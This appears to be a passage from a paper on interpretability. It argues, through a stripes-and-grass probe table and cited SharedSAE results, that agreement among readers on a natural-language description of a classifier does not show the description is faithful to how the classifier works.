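| Probe set | Agreement between readers | Readers' agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass go together in 95% of images | 98% | 94% |
| Every combination is equally common | 98% | 50% |

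The readers understand the description the same way in both rows, but the second row shows that this doesn't mean the description explains the classifier. Someone could easily conclude from the first row that it does.

A strict language bottleneck prevents part of this problem, because the classifier can't label an image without using the description. If the source interprets "a striped animal" as "on grass", the description still affects the labels, but readers won't understand how. In a looser system such as ERIM, which can still compare a new image directly with the support images, the description may have no effect on the labels even if everyone understands it.

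Replacing the text shows whether it has any effect, and moving the same animal from grass to sand shows which visual feature matters. Adding more readers isn't a substitute for either check, because they could all understand the text and still know nothing about how the classifier works.

SharedSAE reports a similar gap inside language models. Labels that were clear for one model tended to be clear for the others, with a correlation of 0.93 for labels based on all the models together. The correlation for faithfulness, which concerns a feature's effect on the model's output, was only 0.37. Ognev and colleagues conclude that two models can associate a feature with similar text but use it differently when predicting the next word.

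How much this matters depends on what the description is for. An unfaithful description may work well for predicting the classifier's labels on familiar photographs, but it is much less useful for fixing mistakes. An engineer who believes the classifier looks for stripes might respond to its errors by collecting more photographs of striped animals. If most of those animals are standing on grass, the new photographs will only strengthen the classifier's reliance on the background.
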